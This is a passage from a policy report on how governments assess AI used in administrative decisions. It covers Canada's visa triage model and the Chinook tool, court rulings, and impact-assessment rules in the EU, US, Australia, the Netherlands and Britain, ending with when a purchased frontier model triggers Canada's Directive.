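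Posts like these can't show that the model caused a refusal or a delay. The posters could not know which tier their file was in, and they rarely mentioned algorithms. There is also no baseline from before the China pilot, because the oldest post dates from three years after it began. People with a refusal or a long wait have more reason to post than people whose visa arrived on time, and the researchers could not recover deleted posts. They present the posts as individual accounts and do not claim that they represent public opinion. The clusters are also imperfect, as one of the quoted posts is about a second permit for a job offer.

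These limits affect the finding about time least, because it doesn't depend on how typical the posters are. A few cases are enough to show that delay can do lasting harm, and officials can overlook that harm when they answer the form's questions about how long a decision's effects last and whether they can be reversed. The finding about nationality is weaker evidence about the system. It shows what applicants suspect, and that the AIA gives them no way to check.

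### Chinook

Immigration lawyers complain most about a different tool, Chinook, an Excel-based program that IRCC officers have used since 2018. It pulls information from the department's case management system and displays many applications on one screen. It also offers ready-made reasons for refusal that officers can adapt. Lawyers mostly learned of Chinook in July 2021, when an IRCC official described it in a court affidavit (Mach, 2026, *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools leads lawyers*). IRCC maintains that Chinook contains no AI and neither makes nor recommends decisions.

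IRCC's public list of tools, *Uses of technology across the department*, describes a spreadsheet aid of this kind and marks its AIA as "in progress". The entry was still there in 2026, eight years after officers began using Chinook. So IRCC has assessed the model that can only approve people, but has not finished assessing the program that helps officers write refusals. Even very simple software can influence a decision by determining what the officer sees first and which reasons are easiest to give. Karina Juma, a co-founder of a group that monitors AI in immigration, told Mach that presenting information in a way that leads to a certain outcome is "basically making a recommendation".

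The Federal Court has been reluctant to examine the role of software in visa decisions. In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), a man refused a work permit argued that the decision rested on AI in the form of Chinook. The court held that the use of AI was irrelevant because an officer had made the decision, and that the only issue was whether the decision was reasonable and the process fair. Prehar points out in *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools* that nobody had briefed the court on how Chinook works. In *Raja*, later that year, the applicant's argument about Chinook failed because he had no evidence that the program had made the officer overlook anything.

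Applicants have done better by challenging the reasons they received. In *Safarian* (2023), the court set aside a study permit refusal because its stock phrases made no sense given the facts. In *Khosravi* (2023), the same judge found that the officer had not properly considered a student's study plan. He didn't know whether Chinook had caused this, but warned that a decision may well be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a "truncated vision" of the application.

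*Mehrara* (2024) examined how Chinook works in the most detail. The court again set aside the refusal because the reasons didn't fit the evidence, but it would not require the government to produce the officer's working notes or the spreadsheet. The officer had testified that she did not know what Chinook's risk indicators were. The judge warned that systematically deleting material the program generates is not best practice. In *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, Karas and Asadi (2026) consider the approach in these rulings cautious and conventional. By 2025, in the visitor visa case *Pjetracaj*, the court asked for "clear evidence" before it would treat the use of Chinook as a problem, according to Mondaq's *How to Challenge a Legal Decision Made With AI*.

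Applicants need evidence of how the tool affected their case, but the government holds most of it. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on *Mehrara*, concludes that critics should look outside the courts, to access-to-information requests and changes in the law. A detailed AIA could supply some of the evidence, such as which fields officers see and how often they open the full file, but only if the form required these details and IRCC finished the assessment.

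The separate assessments also don't capture how the tools work together. A visitor's file can pass through the triage model and then appear in Chinook. Since 2023, another IRCC tool has searched past fraud cases for patterns, which the department uses to select applications for further checks. Each tool's effect may look modest on its own assessment form, but the officer works with a file that reflects their combined effects.

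### Britain's streaming tool

From 2015, the British Home Office used a tool with a similar purpose, a "streaming tool" that sorted visa applicants into three channels, using nationality to help assign a risk score. In June 2020, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and the legal campaign group Foxglove asked the High Court to declare the tool unlawful. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020) sets out their arguments that it discriminated contrary to the Equality Act 2010 and was irrational under common law. They also argued that it encouraged confirmation bias, because officials relied on the score when deciding cases.

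The Home Office backed down before a hearing and suspended the tool from 7 August 2020, so no court ruled on whether it was lawful. According to the claimants' barristers, it committed to carrying out and disclosing equality and data protection assessments for any new system (Monckton Chambers, *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge*, 2020). Computer Weekly (2020) reported that the redesign was due by the end of October.

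Canada's design guards better against confirmation bias, at least on paper, because the visa model can't recommend a refusal and officers don't see its analysis. It is less clearly better on nationality, because IRCC runs separate models for China, India and everywhere else. IRCC initially separated them because those two countries supplied the most applications. That is a sensible statistical reason, but separate models can apply different standards to otherwise similar people. The public AIA doesn't give enough detail about the models' inputs to tell whether these do, which leaves the central question of the British case unanswered. It also took a lawsuit to get the British government to stop using its tool and promise to disclose assessments.

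### Did the assessment change the system?

There is no clear example of the AIA changing how IRCC sorts visas. In a committee meeting recorded on openparliament.ca, an MP asked the immigration minister how the assessment had reduced the risk of bias. The department's statement on bias at that meeting described its review process in general terms, including legal review, privacy analysis and expert vetting of the rules. Most of these checks could have happened without an AIA.

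The AIA was unlikely to have a large effect anyway, because by January 2022 IRCC had already chosen a decision tree, restricted automation to approvals and set up the blind checks. IRCC also had some influence on the AIA. Nalbandian reports that IRCC, as one of the few departments with a working AI system, gave the Treasury Board Secretariat feedback while it was developing the AIA. It is therefore unsurprising that the questionnaire suits a tool like this one.

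Peer review has had at least one documented effect, though on a different IRCC system. In IRCC's *Peer review of the International Experience Canada work permit eligibility model*, outside reviewers read the plans and asked for more clarity about monitoring after launch. IRCC then revised its quality plan to define who was responsible for what. Under the revised plan, officers receive a random sample of applications twice a week for full manual processing. The change is modest, but an assessment ought to produce improvements of this kind.

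### What a frontier model lacks

In early 2026 IRCC also launched IRCC Assistant (Beta), a general-purpose internal AI chatbot for writing, editing, summarising and analysis. The department doesn't allow generative AI "in support of decision-making on client applications", although in the same briefing it lists creating summaries among its uses of generative AI. If a department let officers use a frontier model, through hosted access, to summarise visa files, most of what made the triage model assessable would be missing.

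| What an assessor needs | Visa triage model | Frontier model summarising a visa file |
|---|---|---|
| A limited output | One of three tiers | Any text |
| An answer to compare it with | An officer's own decision on eligibility | No single correct summary |
| A known direction of error | Can wrongly approve eligibility, but can't refuse | Can push an officer towards approval or refusal |
| Traceable reasons | One path through the tree | No readable path from the file to the summary |
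| Control of data and updates | IRCC chose the training data and decides when to retrain | The supplier does both |

The direction of a tool's errors may matter most. IRCC could defend its claim of "little to no impact" because its model only approves, and an officer still checks admissibility afterwards. A frontier model's summary can also err against the applicant. If it leaves out the letter explaining why an applicant will return home, the officer has the truncated view that the judge described in *Khosravi*. Chinook omits material too, but its fixed columns at least make the omissions predictable.

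IRCC's blind check would transfer best. A department could give the same files to two groups of officers, one with the summaries and one without, and compare their decisions. This would measure the summaries' effect on applicants without anyone having to understand the model. It would cost much more than checking a tier, because officers disagree with one another and the department would need enough files to separate that disagreement from the model's influence. The department would also have to repeat the test for each new use and whenever the supplier changed the model.

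## Impact assessment rules in other countries and their record

Canada's Directive makes the department, rather than the company that made the model, responsible for the whole assessment. Other governments divide the work differently, and several have a compliance record to judge them by. An immigration department that bought a frontier model to summarise visa files would face quite different requirements in France, the United States and the United Kingdom.

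| Regime | Trigger | Who assesses | What becomes public | Who checks | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU fundamental rights impact assessment (from December 2027) | First use of a system in a listed high-risk field | The public body | A summary in an EU database, except in fields such as policing and migration | A national regulator receives the results | No automatic consequence |
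| US "high-impact AI" rules | AI output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety | The agency | An inventory of uses, with summaries of waivers and exclusions | A reviewer inside the agency, and the president's budget office | An official may accept the risk, but the agency must stop a use that lacks the required safeguards |
| Australian AI impact assessment | A use that meets criteria in government policy | The agency | A general statement about the agency's AI, not the assessment | Senior officials in the agency | Closer oversight of high-risk uses |
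| Dutch human rights assessment | Mostly the public body's own choice | A mixed team in the public body | Whatever the body chooses to publish | No fixed reviewer | The team can advise against the system |
| British transparency record | A tool that strongly influences decisions about the public, or deals with the public directly | Nobody, since the record only describes the tool | The record | The department and a central digital team | None |

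Only the EU has put its assessment into legislation. The US, Australian and British governments, like Canada's, issue instructions to their own departments and can change them without a vote in the legislature.

### The EU's assessment of each use

Under Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, a public body must assess the effects on fundamental rights before it first uses most kinds of high-risk system. The Act lists the high-risk fields, which include social benefits, hiring, policing and visas. The amended text, reproduced in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, requires the body to describe six things:

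- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific harms they may suffer
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what it will do if those harms occur, including how people can complain

Officials don't calculate a score, and their answers don't trigger stricter duties the way a higher impact level does in Canada. The public body sends the results to a national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, but can proceed without its approval.

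The six items describe the use and include little about the model. A public body has to update its assessment when it considers that one of them has changed, so a new version of the model prompts an update only if officials notice it and conclude that it alters the risks. In similar cases, the body may rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the supplier. This could spare hundreds of town councils from writing the same document about the same product, but the supplier doesn't know who will read the output in a given town hall or how much time they will have to check it.

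CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), from a Spanish consumer federation, criticises the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. A lack of know-how may be a bigger obstacle. *Assessing high-risk AI* (2025), from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, concludes that many of those who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically. The agency interviewed developers, vendors and users in education, employment, migration, law enforcement and social benefits, according to Riehle's *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). Interviews can't show how common the problem is, but these people work in the fields where the assessment will be compulsory. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute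 for Human Rights, already guides public authorities through the assessment in five phases, and the Commission's AI Office must produce an official questionnaire.

The EU gives less weight than Canada or the United States to human involvement when judging a system's risk. Officials at Canada's immigration department (IRCC) rated their triage tools as having "little to no impact" partly because a person makes every refusal. In draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission took the view that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change the system's purpose, according to Data Protection Report (2026), a law firm's blog.

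A system in a listed field escapes the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow procedural task or a task preparatory to an assessment, or meets one of two other conditions, provided that it doesn't profile people. Under the draft guidelines, these exceptions are narrow, but they cover software that extracts information from CVs. The seller of a visa summariser could argue that summarising is preparatory too, but would have to document its reasoning and register the system. If the argument succeeded, the immigration department would not have to do an Article 27 assessment, even though it knows more than the seller about how officers use the summaries. FRA wants the Commission and national authorities to monitor closely how suppliers use these exceptions.

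### A later start

Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed fields. Lawmakers said they delayed it because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities.

The Act will apply to systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly, but suppliers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A ministry that starts using such a system in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years without the assessment. An update to the system's underlying model might end this grace period early if it counted as a significant design change. Suppliers update frontier models often, so the meaning of "significant"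 will matter a good deal.

The 2026 changes also let a public body copy or cite parts of its data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law already requires for risky uses of personal data. This will save work where the two assessments overlap, but it could also encourage officials to treat a privacy assessment as sufficient for questions about discrimination or access to benefits.

### What the EU asks of suppliers

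The AI Act also requires companies that develop general-purpose models to document them for regulators, give information to companies that build products on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model has "high impact capabilities", the company that develops it must also evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The chapter containing these duties has applied since 2 August 2025, and the article on fines for these developers took effect a year later (EdLaw, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*).

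The EU's voluntary Code of Practice gives suppliers a way to show that they comply. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the commitment on management, under which a supplier must decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance that this management is sound. The supplier must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk. This gives a public buyer some assurance that a named part of the company is responsible if a model turns out to be dangerous, but no information about how well the model does a particular task, such as summarising a visa file.

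The code's safety chapter concentrates on very large harms. Every signatory to it must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Both halves of the EU scheme would probably miss a slight bias against applicants from one country, because the bias is too specific for the supplier's tests and officials would probably not notice it.

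Article 25 connects the two halves by setting out the duties that companies along the supply chain have to one another. How well it works depends on how the government buys the model. A developer that builds a high-risk tool on a purchased model must agree in writing with the model's supplier on the information, technical access and other help the developer needs to comply. A department that builds its own visa summariser using hosted access to a model would be the developer, and could insist on such an agreement.

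Staff licences are a harder case. Data Protection Report warns that a public body that uses a general-purpose assistant for a high-risk purpose can become the system's "provider" in law, with the duties the Act gives to developers, including risk management, technical documentation and a declaration that the system conforms to the Act. A caseworker who pastes a benefits claim into a chat window and asks whether to approve it could make the department a provider without anyone there knowing. Under the 2026 amendments, the original supplier must then share technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. But the supplier owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, and one line in the terms of service might be enough. The department could then try to rely on the separate duty to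 make a written agreement, though it is unclear how that duty fits with the exemption.

Supervision is also split. When one company makes both the model and the product, the AI Office generally supervises the product, while national authorities supervise the public bodies that use it. If the AI Office learns that a model has a fault and a national regulator learns that a ministry depends on that model, someone still has to connect the two facts.

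Lawmakers postponed Articles 25 and 27 of the EU AI Act to December 2027. For now, EU law binds model suppliers but doesn't require public bodies to do the fundamental rights assessment. Canadian departments, by contrast, must assess their uses of a model but have no supplier duties to rely on.

### The US rules for "high-impact" AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, set the current US rules in April 2025 in memorandum M-25-21. OMB treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to public services, or health and safety. It lists 15 kinds of use that agencies should presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, eligibility for benefits and risk assessments of people seeking to enter the country. An agency can decide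 that a listed use doesn't meet the definition, but an official must put the decision in writing and the agency must publish a summary.

High-impact uses require seven minimum practices: testing before launch, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, human oversight, a route to human review or appeal, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. The impact assessment covers the expected benefits, the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk then signs it. This internal review is a weaker requirement than outside peer review.

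Several provisions suit purchased models well. Agencies often can't see a supplier's code, model or data, so OMB tells them to test in other ways, such as querying the service and studying the replies, or giving the supplier test data and getting the results back. It also tells agencies to make sure suppliers have not trained their models on the test data. Agencies must have a procedure for reassessment after a significant modification, which OMB defines as a change that makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. That definition could cover an update by the supplier as well as a new use by the agency. Agencies must also safely stop any high-impact use that does not comply with the minimum practices.

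Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. The officer can also waive a practice in writing if following it would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer must renew each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days, and publish a summary.

Whether a use counts as high-impact depends on the phrase "principal basis". Elsewhere in the memo, OMB describes risks that arise even when AI "merely informs" a decision, so its account of risk is broader than its test for high-impact use. An agency could argue that a visa officer decides on the basis of the file and that the summary only helps. But the Department of Veterans Affairs lists "Summarization of Clinical Data" among its high-impact uses, according to Government Executive (2026), so at least one agency accepts that a summary can qualify.

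Everyday uses get much lighter treatment. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report 20 common uses of commercial AI collectively, including drafting documents, summarising long reports and writing code, without a separate entry for each office. Agencies must still report any high-impact use individually. This sensibly avoids thousands of entries about email, but it relies on someone recognising when an employee's summary stops being routine. That is difficult at the present scale. More than three quarters of the large agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025, an OMB official said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

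### What US agencies did

The US record is the most detailed, because agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in 2025. Agencies labelled 445 of these (12.3%) as high-impact, including 215 at Veterans Affairs. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

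That figure measures what agencies reported, and an agency may have tested a system without filling in the field. It also may not reflect updates that some agencies made around 3 April 2026, the deadline for adopting the minimum practices or stopping the use. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that Veterans Affairs completed all nine compliance fields for its 90 operating high-impact uses around then. The State Department gave no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses. NASA told FedScoop that its single high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed no completed independent review. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had published no update when FedScoop checked.

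Some agencies removed AI uses from the rules by relabeling them. Brookings matched uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that, of those flagged as risky in 2024, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of the cases, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Across the whole 2025 inventory, agencies decided that another 110 uses were not high-impact even though OMB's list presumed they were, roughly one for every four that they accepted as high-impact.

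Some of these decisions were right, and the 2025 definition is narrower than the one it replaced. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, called the test "extremely narrow" in an interview with FedScoop. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, argued that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process. Her test would cover far more uses, including some trivial ones, but officials would know how to answer it.

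In April, the Department of Energy relabelled two products of the kind this report covers, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, from high-impact to not high-impact, which exempted both from the minimum practices. The original label may well have been wrong, since an office assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision or action. But the department gave each product a single label, and the right label for a general-purpose assistant can differ from one employee's request to the next.

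Agencies have rarely used waivers. FedScoop found that most inventories did not mention them, and that the Energy Department was among the few agencies with one in use. The department had waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos, but it had also classed the tool as not high-impact, so the tool apparently didn't need a waiver. The low number of waivers is weak evidence of compliance, because an agency can avoid all seven required practices at once by deciding that a use isn't high-impact, whereas a waiver removes only particular practices and needs renewing every year.

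Still, the deadline changed which systems some agencies were running. Veterans Affairs moved four high-impact uses back to development or retired them, and the Labor Department told FedScoop that it had paused or ended any use that did not meet the standards. The agencies may have been planning to drop some of these systems anyway, but this is better evidence of an effect than anything in the record of Canada's visa triage. The effect probably owes more to the deadline and the duty to stop noncompliant uses than to the contents of the assessment form.

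### Australia

Australia's policy on government use of AI dates from September 2024. At first it mainly required agencies to name accountable officials and publish a statement about how they use AI. A second version, from December 2025, added impact assessments for uses that meet certain criteria, such as a material influence on administrative decisions. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which runs the policy, provides the assessment tool. Officials first rate the risks of the proposed use. They can stop there if all the ratings are low. Otherwise they answer detailed questions about fairness, reliability, privacy, transparency and people's ability to contest a decision. Agencies were given time to phase in the assessments, so the available record concerns the older duty to publish statements.

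That duty became mandatory in February 2025. Six months after the policy took effect, researchers at the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society had begun looking for the statements, first with the kind of internet search a member of the public might do and then from official lists of agencies. *Public service struggles with AI transparency reporting* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they found no statement for 30 bodies that the policy might cover, that few agencies provided the clear, direct link the DTA recommends, and that some statements from agencies that do use AI left out required points.

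The DTA considers some of the 30 bodies to be outside the policy. This makes the number less damning, but without an agreed list of who must comply, nobody outside the DTA can calculate a compliance rate. The researchers recommended publishing such a list, putting all the statements in one place and considering consequences for agencies that ignore the rules. A statement takes far less work than an impact assessment, so these gaps are a poor sign for compliance with the newer requirement.

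### The Netherlands

The Dutch interior ministry commissioned its Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment from researchers at Utrecht University, who completed it in 2021, during a scandal in which the tax authority had wrongly treated thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters. The assessment is a structured discussion among a team that might include a lawyer, a data scientist and the manager of the service. They discuss why the government wants the algorithm, what data and methods it uses, and how staff will act on the output. They then identify which rights the algorithm could affect and judge whether the government's aim justifies interfering with them.

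This last step is the main advantage over Canada's questionnaire, where a project can lower its score with safeguards unrelated to its worst risk. A Dutch team has to name the right, weigh the harm against the purpose, and consider whether a less intrusive method would work. But its conclusions depend heavily on who takes part, and two teams could reach opposite answers with no score to compare. The lower house of parliament voted in 2022 to make a human rights assessment compulsory before officials use algorithms to judge people, but there was still no general law when the Netherlands Court of Audit examined the government's AI in 2024.

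In *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Court of Audit reported that 70 public organisations had told it about 433 AI systems. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they were using, and only 5% appeared in the government's public register of algorithms. Because the organisations supplied the information themselves, the true number of systems is probably higher, and any they overlooked are unlikely to have been assessed.

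The court had gone further in 2022, when its auditors examined nine government algorithms directly and found that only three met all of its basic requirements. Nine is too few to generalise from, but the audit provided an outsider's judgement of whether the safeguards existed, which none of the self-assessments can provide.

### Britain

Since 2024, Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard has required central government departments to publish a record of certain algorithmic tools. Each record covers what the tool does, why the department uses it, what data it relies on, who supplied it, and how people oversee it. The record has a place to list any impact assessments, but the standard doesn't require departments to do them.

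Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records in January 2025. *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement* (Sanchez-Graells, 2025) summarises the committee's conclusions, including that slow progress on transparency was putting public trust at risk. The committee wanted better compliance with the standard and stronger spending controls for high-risk uses of AI. The spending controls might achieve more, because a finance ministry can withhold money to prevent a bad purchase that a department could otherwise make and record accurately.

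One advantage of disclosure is that outsiders can see how many services depend on the same general-purpose model, if departments name the supplier and model in each record. A few dozen records show little of this dependence.

### Failures that recur

The figures from these countries measure different things, so they can't be used to rank governments by compliance. But they show similar problems in quite different systems. The most basic problem is that governments have trouble listing the AI they use, and a department can't assess a system it hasn't identified. Purchased models make listing harder because they arrive inside other software and their use spreads from one employee to the next.

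The party that wants a tool used also tends to decide whether the strict rules apply to it. In the United States the agency decides, and under the EU's exceptions the supplier does. Even an honest decision to take a tool out of the high-risk category removes most of the scrutiny that could reveal a mistake. Canada's rules have the same weakness at Level I.

Governments have also postponed compliance deadlines. MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1,700* reports that under the Biden administration's rules, agencies initially listed 227 uses in 2024 that could affect rights or safety. OMB gave agencies another year to comply for 206 uses, according to *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* by BABL AI, a company that sells AI audits. Agencies cited difficulties including independent evaluations and impact assessments, and some were still not ready when the extra year ended.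 The EU's 16-month delay is easier to justify because the standards did not exist, but in both cases public bodies may have used several generations of frontier models without an assessment by the time it becomes compulsory.

Shortages of expertise explain much of this. Sanchez-Graells also reports that a United Nations working group concluded that states are largely buying and using AI without safeguards such as human rights impact assessments. The group found that public buyers know less than their suppliers and have little time to question suppliers' claims. Adding questions to a form would not help these buyers much, but requiring suppliers to answer them might.

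### Which rules come closest

As written, EU law comes closest to handling general-purpose models. Of these governments, only the EU places separate duties on the model's supplier and the public body, and from December 2027 it will require many suppliers to help those who build high-risk systems on their models. The scheme should work best for a tool that a department or contractor builds on a hosted model, because the law then identifies a developer, a supplier and a use. It works worst for AI assistants used by staff, where the supplier may be able to refuse help and the department may not know that a high-risk use has begun.

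The US rules are more useful to an agency buying a model now because they are already in force, set out how to test a model the agency can't inspect, and require the agency to stop using the model if the safeguards are missing. Their weakness is the criterion for when they apply, which lets an agency exclude a summary written by a model on the grounds that a person makes the decision.

Washington State's technology agency, WaTech, has written guidance for the purchase itself. Its *Initial procurement guidelines for public sector procurement, deployment, and monitoring* (2024) covers both generative AI that an agency sets out to buy and "incidental" AI that comes inside another product, such as a chatbot in a maintenance system. None of the national rules deals with incidental AI as directly. A governor's order requires an assessment before any high-risk generative system goes into use, and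 the supplier must certify that it has an AI governance programme consistent with a federal risk framework. WaTech also recommends new tests and assessments when the system or its use changes substantially. But most of the document is advice, and a certificate about how a company manages AI doesn't show how its model treats claimants.

For visa summaries, the best available combination would be the EU's rule for deciding which systems are high-risk, under which a system stays in that category even if an officer is involved, and the United States' duties to test a system and stop using it if necessary. The department could then run a blind check of the summaries even if the supplier told it nothing. It would still need the supplier's help to learn why the summaries were slanted, or whether the next version of the model would have the same slant.

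## Which uses of a purchased model must be assessed

A Canadian department that used a frontier model to summarise visa files would have to complete an AIA. Buying the model would not require one, because the Directive applies to how officials use a system, and a licence for a general-purpose model does not specify the use. A department can therefore comply with the Directive when it buys the model, then breach it a month later under the same licence by summarising visa files without an AIA.

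### The five conditions

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text covers any system, tool or statistical model that officials use to make an administrative decision "or a related assessment about a client", provided the system is in production. In its scope guide, which carries the same date as the June 2025 amendments, the Government of Canada divides this into five conditions, all of which must hold:

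1. The user is a department that the Directive covers. About 97 federal institutions count as departments.
2. The department developed or bought the system after 1 April 2020, or has significantly modified it since.
3. The system plays a part somewhere in the process of making an administrative decision.
4. The system replaces or assists human judgment.
5. The system is in production, which means that it affects real clients.

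A system meets the condition on administrative decisions if it gives the officer information during the process, even if it doesn't recommend a decision and the officer has the final say. The American argument about the "principal basis" for a decision therefore doesn't work here. "Client" includes businesses, people outside Canada and the government's own employees, so the rules also apply when a manager uses a model to shortlist job applicants.

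Software can meet the condition on judgment without using AI. Simple rules meet it if officials relied on their experience and discretion to write them, but software that applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18, does not. A frontier model will usually meet the condition, because people mostly give it tasks that would otherwise take some thought.

Production includes pilots. A department that tries a model on 50 real applications must do the assessment first if the output contributes to decisions on those applications. It doesn't need an assessment to run the same model on sample data in a test environment.

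### Similar tasks on either side of the line

The Government of Canada gives examples of uses inside and outside the Directive. Many of them form pairs:

| Task | Inside the Directive | Outside the Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | A client's information, for an officer deciding eligibility | An unclassified news article, for colleagues |
| Sorting applications | By complexity, using criteria the software defined | By age or province, where legislation sets the rule |
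| Checking applications | Recommending that an officer approve or deny a benefit | Checking that the applicant filled in every mandatory field |
| Working with figures | Estimating the probability that a transaction is fraudulent | Calculating a cost from published prices |
| Writing | An assessment or classification of a client | Drafts and brainstorming that don't affect anyone's rights or interests |

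A general-purpose model could do everything in the table. Whether a use must be assessed depends on whose information goes into the model and what the officer does with the result, and neither appears in the contract.

The examples leave some cases unclear, such as when an officer decides to refuse a visa and then asks a model to write the reasons. The Directive exempts drafting only if it doesn't affect anyone's rights or interests. Writing the reasons could affect them even though the officer has already decided, because courts review visa refusals largely on the reasons given, and a fluent draft could persuade an officer that weak grounds are adequate. The safer reading is therefore that this use requires an AIA, but a department that overlooked the condition on the drafting exemption would conclude that it doesn't.

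Translation is similar. A mistake in translating an applicant's bank letter could cause the application to be refused, even though translating looks like clerical work. The federal police seem to have taken the cautious view of Voice 2 Text, their application that helps with transcription and translation. The Open Government Portal has an AIA for it from December 2024.

Data matching may be the easiest use to misclassify. A ministerial briefing from June 2026 lists it, along with bulk email, among the "administrative tasks" for which IRCC uses AI. But under the scope guide, the Directive covers a system that presents an officer with matched information from several sources if the officer is making an administrative decision. That example also seems to describe much of what Chinook does. Officials who aren't sure whether a decision is administrative are supposed to ask their department's lawyers,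 but this only helps if they realise the classification is in doubt.

### Exempt bodies and systems

Some institutions are outside the Directive because of the laws that created them. The Government of Canada names two, the Canada Revenue Agency and the Invest in Canada Hub. The Directive covers the Department of National Defence but not the Canadian Armed Forces, which don't meet the legal definition of a department. The 2023 text also excluded agents of Parliament, such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposes including them, and the 2025 scope guide doesn't list them as excluded.

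The tax agency is the most significant gap, because it makes decisions about so many people. If it bought the same model as the employment department and used it to summarise objections to tax assessments, it would not have to complete an AIA. However, it could adopt the rules by agreement with the Secretariat.

National security systems are exempt under a separate policy. Departments are still supposed to follow every requirement that wouldn't harm national security, and the Government of Canada notes that some could publish an AIA because the form avoids sensitive details. The advice is sensible, but outsiders cannot tell whether a department has followed it.

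Research and experiments are exempt so that the rules don't discourage researchers from exploring what the technology can do. This exemption could become quite wide for purchased models. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities* (2026) encourages departments that lack the capacity for a full AI project to experiment with free and low-cost tools, including online generative AI, while they train their staff. Employees experiment with an assistant at the same desk where they do their real work, so it is much harder to separate trying the tool from using it than it is with software in a laboratory.

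The exemption for systems from before April 2020 matters less because it can't apply to a newly bought model. An old case management system also loses the exemption if the department upgrades the system's analytical capabilities, as it might by adding a model. A department that can't meet a particular requirement can ask a central architecture board for an exception.

### One licence, three uses

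Suppose an immigration department buys an AI assistant for all its staff and runs it on secure government systems. One officer uses it to draft emails, and another uses it to summarise visa files. A team also connects it to the case system as an agent that reads the queue of applications and recommends some for approval.

| Condition | Drafting emails to colleagues | Summarising a visa file | Agent recommending approvals |
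|---|---|---|---|
| A department that the Directive covers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bought after 1 April 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Part of an administrative decision | No | Yes, because the officer reads the summary before deciding | Yes, because it proposes the decision |
| Assists judgment | Perhaps, but not about a client | Yes, because it selects what the officer sees | Yes |
| Affects real clients | No | Yes, from the first real file | Yes, even in a small pilot |
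| AIA required | No | Yes | Yes |

The purchase itself meets only the conditions about the buyer and the date. When the department signs, no administrative decision depends on the assistant, so officials can correctly conclude that they have nothing to assess.

Nothing then forces officials to reassess how the AI assistant is used. An officer might paste in an applicant's email and ask for a polite reply, then attach the applicant's file to make the reply accurate. The officer might next ask for a list of missing documents, and then for a summary to read before deciding. At some point the AI assistant has started to support an administrative decision, although the officer has used the same window and login throughout. The 2023 text makes the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme responsible for completing the algorithmic impact assessment before production, but here production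 begins when the officer sends a request, which the assistant deputy minister is unlikely to hear about.

The agent could do more damage, since it can work through hundreds of files and steer the officer towards an outcome in each. But its use is easier to notice, because someone has to give it access to the case system, and that person can ask whether there is an AIA. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* tells officials to always consult on whether the Directive applies. It also tells them to start agents with permission only to read and draft, to name an accountable person, and to keep logs that the agent can't alter.

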